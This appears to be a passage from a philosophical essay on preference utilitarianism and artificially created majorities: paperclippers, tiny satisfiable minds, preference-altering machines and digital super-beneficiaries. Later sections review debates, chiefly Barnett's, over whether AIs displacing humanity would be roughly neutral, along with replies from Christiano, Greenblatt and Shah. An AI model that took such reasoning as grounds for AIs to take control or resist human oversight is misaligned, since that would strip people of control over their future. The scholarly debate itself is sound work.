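Tomasik thinks creating an unfulfilled preference is clearly bad but is unsure whether creating a fulfilled one is good. He also sees no obvious way to weigh one against the other, because a person's judgement changes from moment to moment. Someone enduring severe enough torture wouldn't accept any compensation for letting it continue, though the same person might have agreed to the exchange beforehand.

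### What does the person who wants something care about?

The object version also gives new satisfied preferences no value, but for a different reason. Rabinowicz imagines someone who wants to understand the theory of relativity out of pure curiosity. This person is moved by the prospect of understanding the theory, and might not care at all that understanding it would also satisfy one of their preferences. Rabinowicz thinks that when a choice affects nobody else, what counts as good in a moral theory should match what a well-informed person is trying to achieve. The object version meets this requirement, but the satisfaction version may not.

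Rabinowicz also adapts an argument from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. If our only preference were for our preferences to be satisfied, we would have nothing to satisfy. On the satisfaction version, people must therefore care about things like rainforests and relativity for their own sake, even though neither has any value of its own. Rabinowicz can see how getting what we want might be one good among others, but he finds it hard to understand how it could be the only good if everything we want is worthless.

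Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, makes a similar point about what is good for a person. If Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner, she cares about the meeting. She may be indifferent to the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him. Van Weelden notes that people who disagree about which of these is good for Evangeline can still agree about how well off she is.

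This argument is a strong objection to manufacturing satisfied beings. A paperclipper wants paperclips, and it wants more satisfied paperclippers only if they would make clips. Before the tiny, easily satisfied minds exist, there may be nobody who wants them to exist. If so, a preference utilitarian who builds them can't claim to be giving anyone what they want, which was supposed to be the point of the theory.

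In a review of the joint paper, McNaughton and Garrard (1996) argue that the object version isn't really utilitarian. Utilitarians value lives going well, but the object version lets the preferences of actual people decide what is valuable. If those people preferred a world without sentient beings, such a world could be valuable even though nobody would be there to benefit.

Rabinowicz accepts that actual preferences settle what is good even in imaginary situations. If we now want the rainforest to survive even in a world where nobody would care about it, then its survival would be good there. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Krister Bykvist, in which a standard such as a metal bar in Paris fixes the length of a metre. If we imagine a world where the bar is longer, we don't conclude that a one-metre umbrella would be shorter there, because we still use our own standard to describe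 that world.

This makes the object version very resistant to a manufactured majority. If we would hate a galaxy full of tiny minds, that outcome is bad, however satisfied the minds would be. But if most existing preferences belong to paperclippers, the same rule makes paperclips good in every imaginable world, including one with only humans who have never heard of them. Another reviewer, van Roojen (1996), makes the general point that, depending on what we actually want, the object version could recommend decidedly anti-utilitarian choices for people who want something else.

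### Beings we haven't made yet

It is unclear which preferences belong on the object version's fixed list. If it includes only those of beings alive today, we could ignore everyone born tomorrow. Tomasik thinks we should presumably count future beings, but he points out that this is circular, because what we ought to do would then depend on who will exist, which itself depends on what we do.

His solution is to judge each choice by the preferences of everyone who would exist if we made it. If one option creates a being who wishes it had never existed and another creates a being who doesn't mind existing, the second option is better, all else being equal.

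That seems right in his example, but it may again favor creating the tiny minds. If we create them, nearly all the preferences in the resulting world are theirs, and these are fully satisfied. If we score each world by its own inhabitants' preferences, the world with the tiny minds scores 1,000 and the world with ten new humans scores 500. Choosing the world with the higher score means adding up the preferences of whoever exists in each outcome, just as the satisfaction version does.

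We could avoid this by counting only the preferences of beings who will exist whatever we choose. The tiny minds' preferences would then have no bearing on whether we should create them, but neither would the preferences of a being whose whole life would be miserable. If no existing being minded, creating that miserable being would be neither good nor bad, which is hard to believe. A better rule might borrow from anti-frustrationism and count a new being's frustrated preferences but not its satisfied ones. Tomasik's being who wishes it had never existed would then have a frustrated preference that counts against creating it.

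On this combined rule, the tiny minds are worth nothing in themselves, and the ten humans are worth −100 because some of their preferences would be frustrated. Existing people's preferences also count, so we should create the humans if existing people's desires for more humans have a combined strength of more than 100. Counting only beings who will exist whatever we choose could also favour the humans if somebody already wanted them, but under the combined rule that desire must outweigh the humans' own frustration.

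### Should we ask beings who will never exist?

We could put every possible being on the list, including those who might not exist. Carlsmith shows that this seemingly more generous approach has bizarre results.

Suppose a builder has enough steel for 10,000 clips and is deciding whether to create Clippy, who wants as many clips as possible but doesn't care who makes them. Building her would use 3,000 clips' worth of steel, so she could make only 7,000, while the builder could make 10,000 alone. By Clippy's own standards, it is better if the builder makes the clips and never creates her, even though creating her might seem kind because she could then make clips. If the builder did create her, she would be angry that the steel hadn't all gone into clips.

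A hedonist doesn't face this problem, because a being who never exists never feels pleasure. But a preference can be about a world that its holder isn't in. If we count Clippy's preferences even in worlds where she doesn't exist, we should also count those of every other possible being whose preferences don't require it to exist. There are infinitely many such beings, and between them they want every possible thing.

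Carlsmith isn't sure what would follow, but he suggests that their preferences might all cancel out. For every possible being that wants an outcome with strength w, there is another that wants to avoid it just as strongly. If the outcome satisfies the first being to degree s, it satisfies the second to degree 1 − s. Together they contribute

ws + w(1 − s) = w,

whatever happens. If we could match up every possible being in this way, no outcome would be better than any other. Rabinowicz makes the same complaint about imagining ourselves in every hypothetical person's position. There are too many conflicting points of view, and they may well neutralise each other. He therefore counts only actual preferences, although he admits that he can't give a deeper reason for favouring the actual over the merely possible.

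Carlsmith considers counting Clippy's preferences only in worlds where she exists. The preferences of merely possible beings would then not count, but we would have a reason to create Clippy and let her make 7,000 clips, even though she would prefer that we make 10,000 without creating her. He doesn't know of an attractive alternative.

### A machine that makes random aims

Real beings may be just as hard to serve. Carlsmith imagines a machine that keeps producing AI systems, each trying to satisfy a different, randomly chosen ranking of possible worlds. The systems will never see or affect his part of the universe, but as a preference utilitarian he still has to rearrange it to suit them, and do so again as more of them appear. He imagines realising that he is devoting his life to randomising the world, and wondering whether he should build a utopia instead.

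If he controlled the machine, the three views would imply different choices. An anti-frustrationist would switch it off, since systems with random aims are bound to be disappointed. A defender of the satisfaction version might adjust it to produce systems that like things the way they are. On the object version, the right choice would depend on what existing beings wanted from the machine. But in Carlsmith's story, the machine runs no matter what he does. Once the systems it produces exist, all three views imply that he should take their wishes into account, as he would anyone else's.

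Random aims largely cancel out. Suppose Carlsmith's preference for keeping a garden has a strength of 1,000, and each new system has a preference of strength 1 that is equally likely to be for or against keeping it. Among n new systems, the difference between the numbers for and against is typically about √n, so it would take about a million systems to have even a one in six chance of outweighing him. If every system wanted the garden gone, 1,001 would be enough. Anyone who wanted to outweigh existing preferences by creating new systems would therefore need far fewer if they all had the same aim.

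### Changing people to fit the world

We could also raise the total without creating anyone, by changing what existing beings want. Zinke points out that we can satisfy a preference by altering either the world or the preference. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, we could give her an apple or make her want the banana.

Zinke thinks changing what people want is sometimes right. As a teenager, Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, so her parents might encourage an interest in painting. Later she wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while her husband Ben wants to go to the sea. They can't afford both and won't go separately. If one of them came to share the other's taste, they could both have what they wanted.

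Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and replaces them with the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone in would maximize the existing population's preference satisfaction, and creating new people to plug in would add still more. Zinke finds it counterintuitive that we should all be plugged in, and says that any reader who doesn't can stop reading there.

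One might object that Ann wants to keep the preferences she has. Zinke replies that the machine could change this wish first, leaving nothing to violate. This reply works only if a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it. We don't usually think promises to the dead stop counting, and Ann would have good reason to complain about the plan while she could still understand it.

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would replace his interest in his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking with desires that are easier to satisfy. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, changes the case so that Arneson would spend his days happily reading about science. St. Jules argues that if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, taking the pill would be worse for him, even though it would give him more satisfaction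 over his lifetime.

Suppose Arneson's present preferences have a combined strength of 100. Without the pill, 80 units will be satisfied. With it, only 10 will be, but he will also have a new, fully satisfied desire of strength 120. The satisfaction version favours the pill, by 130 to 80 if the old preferences still count and by 120 to 80 if they don't. If we go by the preferences he has now, he should refuse it, by 80 to 10.

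Anti-frustrationism is less reliable here. If the old preferences still count after they are erased, the pill raises his frustration from 20 to 90, and he should refuse it. If they don't, the pill lowers his frustration from 20 to 0, and he should take it. An anti-frustrationist who wants to reject the pill must therefore hold that erasing a preference doesn't end its frustration.

Defenders of the pill might compare Arneson to a child who refuses to think about what he will want later. St. Jules replies that the child will have those later wants anyway, whereas Arneson will have his new desire only if he takes the pill, so refusing it doesn't neglect any wish he will ever have. For the same reason, St. Jules thinks replacing a person's desires is like killing someone and creating a happier person in their place. He favours what he calls preference-affecting views, which support satisfying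 preferences but are neutral about creating satisfied ones.

The same choice arises for one human and 9,999 paperclippers who share an aim. If all their preferences are linear and equally strong, turning everything into clips gives a total of 9,999. We could raise this to 10,000 by making the human want clips too, or by making all the paperclippers want what the human wants and filling the galaxy with gardens. If erased preferences don't count, the only drawback of either plan under the satisfaction version is the resources it uses, and changing one mind presumably takes fewer than changing 9,999.

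Zinke suggests a rule: satisfy actual preferences first, and change them only when they can't be satisfied, for example because they conflict. This would keep most of us out of the machine. But the human's preferences conflict with the paperclippers', so the rule seems to allow us to change the human's. Zinke also doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify any such rule, because the reasons for it seem to come from autonomy or personal identity, and in the theory only satisfaction has value. This is a fair criticism of the satisfaction version. A defender of the object version can answer more simply that making people want something else does nothing to bring about what they want now.

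### When the majority is already there

The object version protects best against a manufactured majority, particularly if we also count the frustration of any beings we create. It gives us no reason to build satisfied minds that nobody wants, or to rewrite the minds we have. But it protects only what existing beings care about, so if most of them wanted to be outnumbered by tiny minds, it would require us to build those minds.

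It also can't undo what somebody has already done. Suppose that everyone objects to the creation of paperclippers, but one enthusiast builds 9,999 of them overnight, perhaps by copying a single digital mind. The object version and anti-frustrationism both condemned this plan yesterday. Today the paperclippers exist, with preferences as real as anyone else's. If their preferences are linear and they share an aim, the total frustration is

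F = 9,999h + (1 − h) = 1 + 9,998h,

where h is the human's share of the resources. Frustration is lowest when the human gets nothing. The object version agrees, because the paperclippers' preferences are now on its list.

The enthusiast has therefore got what he wanted by doing something that both views forbade. We could refuse to count beings that someone created to change the outcome, but the paperclippers didn't choose to exist, and they want clips as much as they would if they had evolved on a distant planet. Punishing the enthusiast might discourage others from doing the same, but it wouldn't give the human any of the galaxy back.

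## What follows if the majority are artificial minds?

The enthusiast could build 9,999 paperclippers overnight only because digital minds are easy to copy. Breeding that many living aliens would take much longer. If artificial minds can have preferences that count, a non-human majority may be most likely to arise through them. People would also have some say in what artificial minds want, unlike what distant aliens want.

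### Copies and utility monsters

Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism with the case of a utility monster, a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose. Suppose a loaf of bread adds 1 to the total when a hungry human eats it and 1,000,000 when the monster does, and the monster never gets full. Utilitarianism then implies that every loaf should go to the monster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could make this a practical problem. They think "monster" is an offensive word for a being with great needs or a wonderful life, so they call such a being a super-beneficiary.

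Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population, which is easy to imagine, leads to the same result.

Digital minds could reach such numbers quickly. If a mind copied itself once a day, and all its copies did the same, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. They would need enough computers to run on, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that the supply could grow quickly as long as the computers' output paid for making them.

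Copies of an AI that wants to maximize paperclips all share that aim, so each paperclip satisfies a preference of every copy and counts once for each of them. Human children don't reliably share their parents' aims.

An exact copy of an artificial mind might be the same person running in two places rather than a new being, in which case perhaps its preferences should count only once. This rule would stop someone from dominating the total by making copies, but only until the copies had different experiences and began to differ.

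A digital mind might also need much less energy to keep alive than a human. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that supports one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life.

Digital minds could probably also think thousands of times faster than we do. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly as much hardware as running a second copy, at least at first, but the extra thinking time goes to a mind that already exists. Someone who sees no value in creating new satisfied beings can ignore the benefits to extra copies, but still has to count an existing mind's wish for a thousand more years of thought.

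A designer could also make minds that are easy to satisfy, such as tiny ones that want a single bit switched on. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that stricter rules about which preferences count would exclude all such minds. If a preference counts only when the being endorses it or has feelings about it, a designer could probably build minds that meet that condition. If the being has to want recognisable goods such as love and knowledge, virtual reality could supply close equivalents.

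They are less sure about minds with superhumanly strong preferences, because the strengths of different minds' preferences are hard to compare. Giving every being an equal say would keep such minds from outweighing everyone else, but it would not keep large numbers of copies from doing so, since each copy would also get an equal say.

The best size for a mind depends on how fast the strength of its preferences grows with its cost. Suppose a mind that uses r units of resources has preferences of strength rᵃ, all satisfied. A budget of R pays for R/r of these minds, so the total is

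(R/r) × rᵃ = R × rᵃ⁻¹.

The best option is to build the smallest minds that count if a is less than 1, and to put all resources into one giant mind if a is more than 1. Human-sized minds would be best only if something special happened at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence. Even then, a human brain might not be the best design, because much of it processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else and matter just as much.

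Shulman and Bostrom list nine such routes to a super-beneficiary, including some that matter only on other theories of welfare. For example, evolution may have made our pains more intense than our pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal can add nearly as many. A designer wouldn't have to copy this imbalance. Since any one route might be enough, it would be risky to assume that none will work.

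### Does it matter what the artificial minds want?

Suppose we are going to share the universe with a vast number of artificial minds. Many people think it is extremely important to align them with us, which here means making them share human preferences. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that total utilitarians have no clear reason to agree. His argument goes roughly as follows:

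1. Total utilitarianism counts beings because they are conscious or because they have preferences. It gives no extra credit for sharing human preferences.
2. Alignment work changes which preferences AIs have.
3. AIs will probably get what they want whether or not we do this work.
4. So alignment work doesn't clearly raise the total, and its value may be roughly neutral.

The conclusion is nearly right for preference utilitarians if AIs will get what they want either way. Suppose there are 9,999 AIs and one human, all with equally strong preferences. If the AIs want paperclips and turn everything into paperclips, the total is 9,999 satisfied preferences. If we align them to want gardens, as the human does, and they fill the galaxy with gardens, the total is 10,000. Alignment raises the total by only about one part in 10,000, which is less than adding two more satisfied AIs that want paperclips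 would have raised it.

Barnett accepts that his argument would be much weaker if alignment made future minds more likely to be conscious, but he doubts that it would. Octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in octopuses and in us, it may not be rare. He adds that most theories of consciousness don't require anything peculiar to biology.

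Aligned AIs might also be keener than unaligned ones to create happy beings, since some humans want this. Barnett replies that few humans are total utilitarians and that many of our preferences conflict with maximising total utility. Most people want to preserve wild places, for example. Unaligned AIs that didn't care about nature might build data centres there and run enormous numbers of conscious minds.

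He also doubts that unaligned AIs would have aims as odd as making paperclips, because they would learn largely from human data and pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. A preference utilitarian doesn't need this to be true, because satisfying an AI's preference for making paperclips adds just as much to the total as satisfying a person's preference for gardening.

Barnett thinks alignment could turn out to be good or bad for total preference satisfaction, and that we have only weak reasons to expect one rather than the other. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is worthless. He mainly opposes an argument that treats human extinction caused by AI like extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid might leave an empty universe, whereas AIs that replaced us would probably build a civilisation of their own.

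He also cares about alignment for the sake of people alive now. They don't want to die, and AIs that shared their preferences would try to keep them alive. But he thinks delaying AI could be bad for the same people, because AI might make them much richer and help them live longer. He cites models by the economist Chad Jones, some of which imply that these benefits could be worth a one-in-three chance of extinction. The acceptable risk in these models is far lower if the benefit of extra wealth shrinks quickly as people get richer, unless AI also makes them live longer.

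A total preference utilitarian counts everyone alive today, but eight billion people would make little difference to a sum that included trillions of digital minds. Barnett's case for alignment therefore depends on giving existing people special weight, so that their survival is a priority. He says he finds both this view and total utilitarianism appealing.

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad question alignment with human preferences for a different reason. Some humans are sociopaths or sadists, so what humans want may be a poor guide to what AIs should want. This objection relies on judging some preferences bad, whereas Barnett's argument treats all preferences alike.

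### Children or companies?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked a similar question in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* In a passage that Barnett quotes, Christiano says many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do. He thinks they are comparing AIs to children, and that it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising its own strange version of profit, just as our automated children might spread through it making their own strange kind of art.

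*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains that Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI can suffer in a way that should concern us, and whether its preferences are good ones, so that we should be glad for it to take our place. We might owe an AI kindness even if we don't want it to replace us.

For a total preference utilitarian, these questions are much closer together. If the automated PepsiCo consists of trillions of minds that all want profit and get it, the theory implies that this is an excellent future. Christiano's comparison therefore seems to be a reason to reject the theory, not a sign that Barnett has misapplied it. The comparison would affect the total only if an automated company had no preferences that counted.

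Barnett replies that human desires can look arbitrary too. He doesn't think a person's wish for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip, and either might bring conscious satisfaction if fulfilled. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he says he would give unaligned AIs legal standing and some control of the future, just as he would give some control to children who don't share all his values. Sharing control with minds that have odd tastes is reasonable, but maximising total preference satisfaction may require giving them all of it.

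Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs could still be good successors. One of his examples is a civilisation that develops inside a simulation and eventually learns about the world outside. A commenter objected that if you would rather hand the universe to this civilisation than take a 10 per cent risk of extinction, you must be hoping that its values are a lot like yours. The commenter's point was that a civilisation with such values would count as aligned, even if nobody had designed it to be.

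### Would a world run by AIs satisfy many preferences?

Barnett's argument depends heavily on AIs getting what they want, and they might not. One reply pointed out that the AIs in charge might build other AIs as workers and give them quite different aims. If an AI that wants only to make paperclips rules 999,999 workers that want something else, only one mind in a million is satisfied.

Suppose every AI wants to make as many copies of itself as possible. Their numbers would grow until they had just enough resources to survive, and after that most could not copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom describe similar pressures in an ordinary economy, where copying could continue until wages barely covered the cost of running a mind. Owners might also delete older minds to make room for better ones, and huge numbers of minds would then die young.

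The same reply to Barnett suggested that there might be hardly any minds. Perhaps machines no smarter than a honeybee could do nearly all the work of making paperclips. A single paperclipper could then fill the galaxy with clips and still add only one satisfied preference to the total.

These possibilities seriously weaken Barnett's third step. Some of the futures that AIs might produce would satisfy vastly more preferences than others, so a preference utilitarian can't be indifferent between them all. This doesn't show that human control would be better, since humans might create miserable workers too.

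Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argued that Barnett focused on the wrong source of value. Barnett had written mostly about economic activity, in which minds produce and consume things for ordinary reasons, whereas Greenblatt expects nearly all future value to come from people deliberately trying to create it. In his example, people with 10 per cent of the wealth want to do as much good as they can, and the rest want status. The status-seekers might spend their money on the best land on Earth or the prettiest stars, leaving the others to buy most of the computing power cheaply.

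To see how much this could matter, suppose a unit of resources produces 1,000 units of satisfaction when someone uses it to create satisfied minds, and 1 unit otherwise. If 10 per cent of resources go to creating satisfied minds, the total per unit is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9.

More than 99 per cent of this total comes from the tenth of resources used deliberately to create satisfied minds. If AIs took over and used only 1 per cent of resources this way, the total would fall to about 11. If they used 20 per cent, it would rise to about 201. The total would therefore depend mostly on whether humans or AIs were more likely to want to create satisfied minds.

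Barnett didn't accept that ordinary consumption matters so little. If an AI makes itself extremely happy for selfish reasons, he saw no reason to count that happiness for less than happiness an altruist creates. He is right about that, but Greenblatt can reply that selfish beings have little reason to create many others, so there would be fewer beings to be happy.

Greenblatt's argument also relies on the satisfaction version of the theory, since under the object version, creating minds that nobody already wants has no such value. Greenblatt says he ultimately cares about what he would want after careful reflection, not about a simple form of total utilitarianism, and he expects other thoughtful humans to be more likely to agree with him.

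Another critic was Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment. *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies* preserves part of his side of the exchange. He found it odd to expect AIs with unknown values to serve total utilitarianism better than humans, some of whom are already total utilitarians. In his simple model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI gives each of those thousand equal weight, so Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000.

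An unaligned AI instead gets S sets of values, picked at random from the million. The chance that Shah's are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, their weight is 1/S. Their expected weight is

(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000,

whatever S is. By his own standards, then, alignment is a thousand times better.

Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make us fear the next generation of humans, whose values will also differ from ours. Hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago, so perhaps hardly anyone will be in another 500. Shah answered that he has much more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI. He also thinks that empathy and the capacity to feel pleasure and pain help explain why some humans become utilitarians, and that AIs might lack these traits. But he conceded that his model didn't capture his actual views about how much chance affects whether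 people become utilitarians.

Shah's model seems right about most values. Someone who wants there to be violins has reason to worry about putting an agent with random aims in charge. But total preference utilitarianism is unusual, because paperclippers who have never heard of it may still raise the total a great deal by getting what they want. The model shows how much weight the theory would have in the AIs' decisions, not how well the AIs would do by its standards. The two could differ completely if nearly all the satisfaction came from minds pursuing other aims, though they would be close if Greenblatt is right about deliberate creation.

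Barnett suspected that many of his critics were simply partial to humanity. Greenblatt answered by comparing three societies:

- humans very similar to us;
- humans who resemble us in almost every way, except that their genes make them care ultimately only about paperclips, however long they reflect;
- aliens who are extremely different from us but have something like our ideas of morality, happiness and altruism, and care about them roughly as much as we do.

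He would be about equally happy with the first society and the aliens, and quite unhappy with the paperclip-loving humans. So he favours certain values, whether or not humans hold them. This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, but a total preference utilitarian can't give it, because they have no reason to mind the paperclip-loving humans if those humans get their paperclips.

A commenter, calebp, gave a more cautious reason to support alignment. If we keep control and later decide that AIs should fill the universe, we can still let them, whereas we might not be able to undo a takeover. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special, since humans would be the ones deciding. Keeping control is useful to a preference utilitarian only if the people in charge would be willing to give it up when that would increase total preference satisfaction, and it is not obvious that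 they would.

### Why other moral theories face the problem too

Shulman and Bostrom argue that even people who aren't utilitarians can't ignore utility monsters, because most of us accept principles that would give digital minds large claims on shared resources. Many people also believe they have a right to keep what they own, even if someone else would benefit more from it, but in their view this right isn't enough to avoid the problem.

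People often propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a response to job losses caused by AI. Suppose a fund pays 100 humans $1,000 a month each, and 9,900 digital minds then become entitled to equal payments. If the fund doesn't grow, everyone now gets $10 a month. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human would starve. If the fund instead spent each dollar where it did the most good, nearly all the money would go to the digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

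Democracy raises the same difficulty. If each digital mind had a vote, digital minds could soon control taxes and property law, and our right to keep what we own would depend on how they voted. We could protect ourselves by limiting how often digital minds copy themselves, but we would object strongly to similar limits on human parents.

Shulman and Bostrom think some limits could still be fair. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict how many they made. We might require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. And if people could copy themselves, we might make them share one vote with their copies, so that nobody could win an election by buying computers to run more copies.

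If a preference utilitarian divides one being's weight among its copies, and each copy wants things as strongly as the original did, each copy's preferences get less than their full weight because of how it came to exist. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a contrary principle, that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they were made. A voting rule can avoid this conflict because it settles who holds power without implying that copies matter less.

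### Leaving humans a ten-thousandth

If super-beneficiaries already exist, simple utilitarianism implies giving them everything and letting humanity die out once humans are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They expect advanced technology to create so much wealth that the human share would still be vast, perhaps at least 90 per cent as good for us as having everything.

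The table uses their estimates for the compromise and the simplifying assumption that each side sees no value in an outcome that gives everything to the other.

| Who gets the resources | Value by total utilitarian standards | Value by ordinary human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | 0 | 100% |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100% | 0 |
| Humans get 0.01%, super-beneficiaries the rest | 99.99% | 90% |

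If nobody yet knows who will gain control, both sides have good reason to agree to this compromise in advance. Let p be the chance that humans would get everything without an agreement. Going without one is then worth p by human standards, so the compromise is better if p is below 90 per cent. By total utilitarian standards it is worth 1 − p, so the compromise is better if p is above 0.01 per cent. Both sides therefore do better by sharing if p is between 0.01 and 90 per cent.

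But if the super-beneficiaries' preferences are linear in resources, a strict maximiser would still give them our last ten-thousandth once they were in control. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that the hard part is finding an arrangement that lasts when one side could ignore it.

They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the arrangement going. This could change which outcome has the higher total. Suppose that setting aside a ten-thousandth of the galaxy for a human deprives each of 9,999 paperclippers of a ten-thousandth of what it wants. If each paperclipper also wants the human to keep that share, at least a ten-thousandth as strongly as it wants clips, the total is higher when the human keeps it, so the designers would have to make the paperclippers only very slightly kind.

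Some people will think it wrong to design a mind to accept our privileges. We would probably be uneasy about parents who engineered their children's genes to make them obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds may have no natural preferences for a programmer to leave alone. Somebody has to choose their aims, and might as well choose ones that lead to good results. A human child might also have deeper wishes that conflicted with the engineered ones, but a designer might be able to avoid this conflict in a digital mind.

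Bradley and Saad (2025) are less optimistic. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, we will find it extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten us. A total preference utilitarian has no objection to designed preferences as such, since they count like any others once a mind has them, but may object to changing a mind that already exists. If the enthusiast's paperclippers already exist and want only clips, they have a reason to refuse being made even very slightly kinder, because they would end up with fewer clips.

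## What could replace maximum preference satisfaction as the target?

Someone who refuses to turn the galaxy into paperclips needs a theory to replace total preference utilitarianism. One way to compare the candidates is to apply them all to the same case. Of every 10,000 beings, 9,999 are paperclippers with a shared aim and linear preferences, and one is human. Maximizing total satisfaction leaves the human with nothing. A rival theory might avoid this result and still be worse because of what it implies in other cases.

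### Counting only pleasure and pain

To a hedonist, paperclips matter only if they make the paperclippers happy, so if the 9,999 paperclippers feel nothing, the hedonist ignores them. Hedonism also gives a better answer about the distant sadists who want suffering in a patch of desert. They never find out what happens there, so they get no pleasure to weigh against the victim's pain. But a large enough audience that watched and enjoyed the suffering could still outweigh the victim.

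But hedonism doesn't protect the human. Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of pleasure if the human makes a garden with it, 2 units if it becomes clips for conscious paperclippers to enjoy, and 1,000 units if someone uses it to build tiny minds that feel as much pleasure as possible. A hedonist should then use every unit to build tiny minds and leave nothing for the human or the paperclippers. If nobody can build new minds, every unit should go to clips.

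Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a hedonistic utilitarian with enough power would have a reason to turn our atoms into hedonium, an imagined material that produces pleasure as efficiently as possible. Carlsmith calls this utilitarianism's own paperclipper problem, with hedonium in place of paperclips. People often make this complaint about negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but it also applies to classical utilitarianism.

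Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he thinks it foolish to scorn pleasure as if it were only what a rat on a heroin drip feels. The best pleasures might be far beyond anything we have felt. He is more doubtful about what a friend of his calls "pleasure blips", which are so small and brief that there hardly seems to be anyone having them.

Hedonism can also require us to override people for their own good. Carlsmith has met people who accept that, side effects aside, they ought to push him into an experience machine and trap him there even though he adamantly objects, though he doesn't expect them to do it.

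A hedonist can reply that a person isn't a unified self. Tomasik compares a decision to an election among the parts of a brain, and suggests that the losing side still matters. Suppose you could have a day at an amusement park if you accepted a kick in the knee, and you refuse, although your neurons would on the whole accept the trade. Tomasik's instinct is that we shouldn't kick you, but he also feels sorry for the neurons that miss out on the rides. If you accepted the trade although your neurons would dislike the kick more than they would like the rides, he would be more inclined to stop you.

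He adds that our guesses about your brain may be less accurate than your own, and that the power to overrule people invites corruption. These are good practical reasons for a hedonist to respect a refusal, but they would not apply to an incorruptible ruler who could read brains perfectly.

### Does averaging help?

Maximizing average rather than total preference satisfaction changes nothing in the case of one human and 9,999 paperclippers, because the population is fixed. Averaging was supposed to help when someone proposes creating enough new beings to form a majority, since adding billions of barely satisfied beings may lower the average.

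Even this protection may fail in a large universe. Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) examines the effect of a background population, meaning beings whose existence and welfare don't depend on our choices. These might include past animals and distant aliens. The background population doesn't affect which outcome has the higher total, but it can change which has the higher average.

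Suppose the background contains Z beings whose average score is c, and we add N beings whose average score is a. The average for everyone then changes by

N(a − c)/(N + Z).

If Z is enormous compared with N, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the highest N(a − c). This is the quantity that critical-level utilitarianism maximises. That view works like the total view, except that a new being adds only the amount by which its score exceeds a fixed level, here c. If c is zero, the two views are the same.

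Tarsney and Thomas write about welfare, but the arithmetic works for preference satisfaction too. Suppose we can create either ten humans with a score of 50 each or 1,000 tiny minds with a score of 2 each. If nobody else exists, averaging favours the humans by 50 to 2. Now add a background population with an average of zero. The new averages are

500/(10 + Z) for the humans and 2,000/(1,000 + Z) for the tiny minds.

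These are equal when Z is 320. With any larger background, someone who wants the highest average should create the tiny minds, just as someone who wants the highest total should.

The result depends on how well the background beings are doing. If their average is 3, each tiny mind falls below it, so creating tiny minds lowers the overall average and the averaging view favors creating humans instead. But if the background average is 60, creating humans lowers it too. Someone who wanted to maximize the average and learned that distant galaxies were full of blissful aliens would have a reason not to have children, even if the children would be happy and never meet an alien.

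Tarsney and Thomas argue that the actual background is very large. About 100 billion humans have ever lived. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs went extinct, and a tenth of them died each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived since then. Even if we give each mammal less weight for its fewer neurons and shorter life, together they count for about 2 × 10¹³ humans, roughly 3,000 times the present human population. Tarsney and Thomas don't claim to know the average welfare in the background. It might be slightly below zero if most of these beings are small wild animals, and almost anything if most belong to advanced alien civilisations.

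Distant paperclippers don't belong to the background if we count preferences, because each clip we make satisfies their preferences a little more, but they could if we count only pleasure, since they never hear about our clips.

One response is to average only over beings in the part of the universe that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set two people who hold the same theory against each other. In their example, one agent must create either someone with a welfare of 0 who will die before Ben chooses, or someone with a welfare of −1 who will live alongside the people Ben creates. Ben will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

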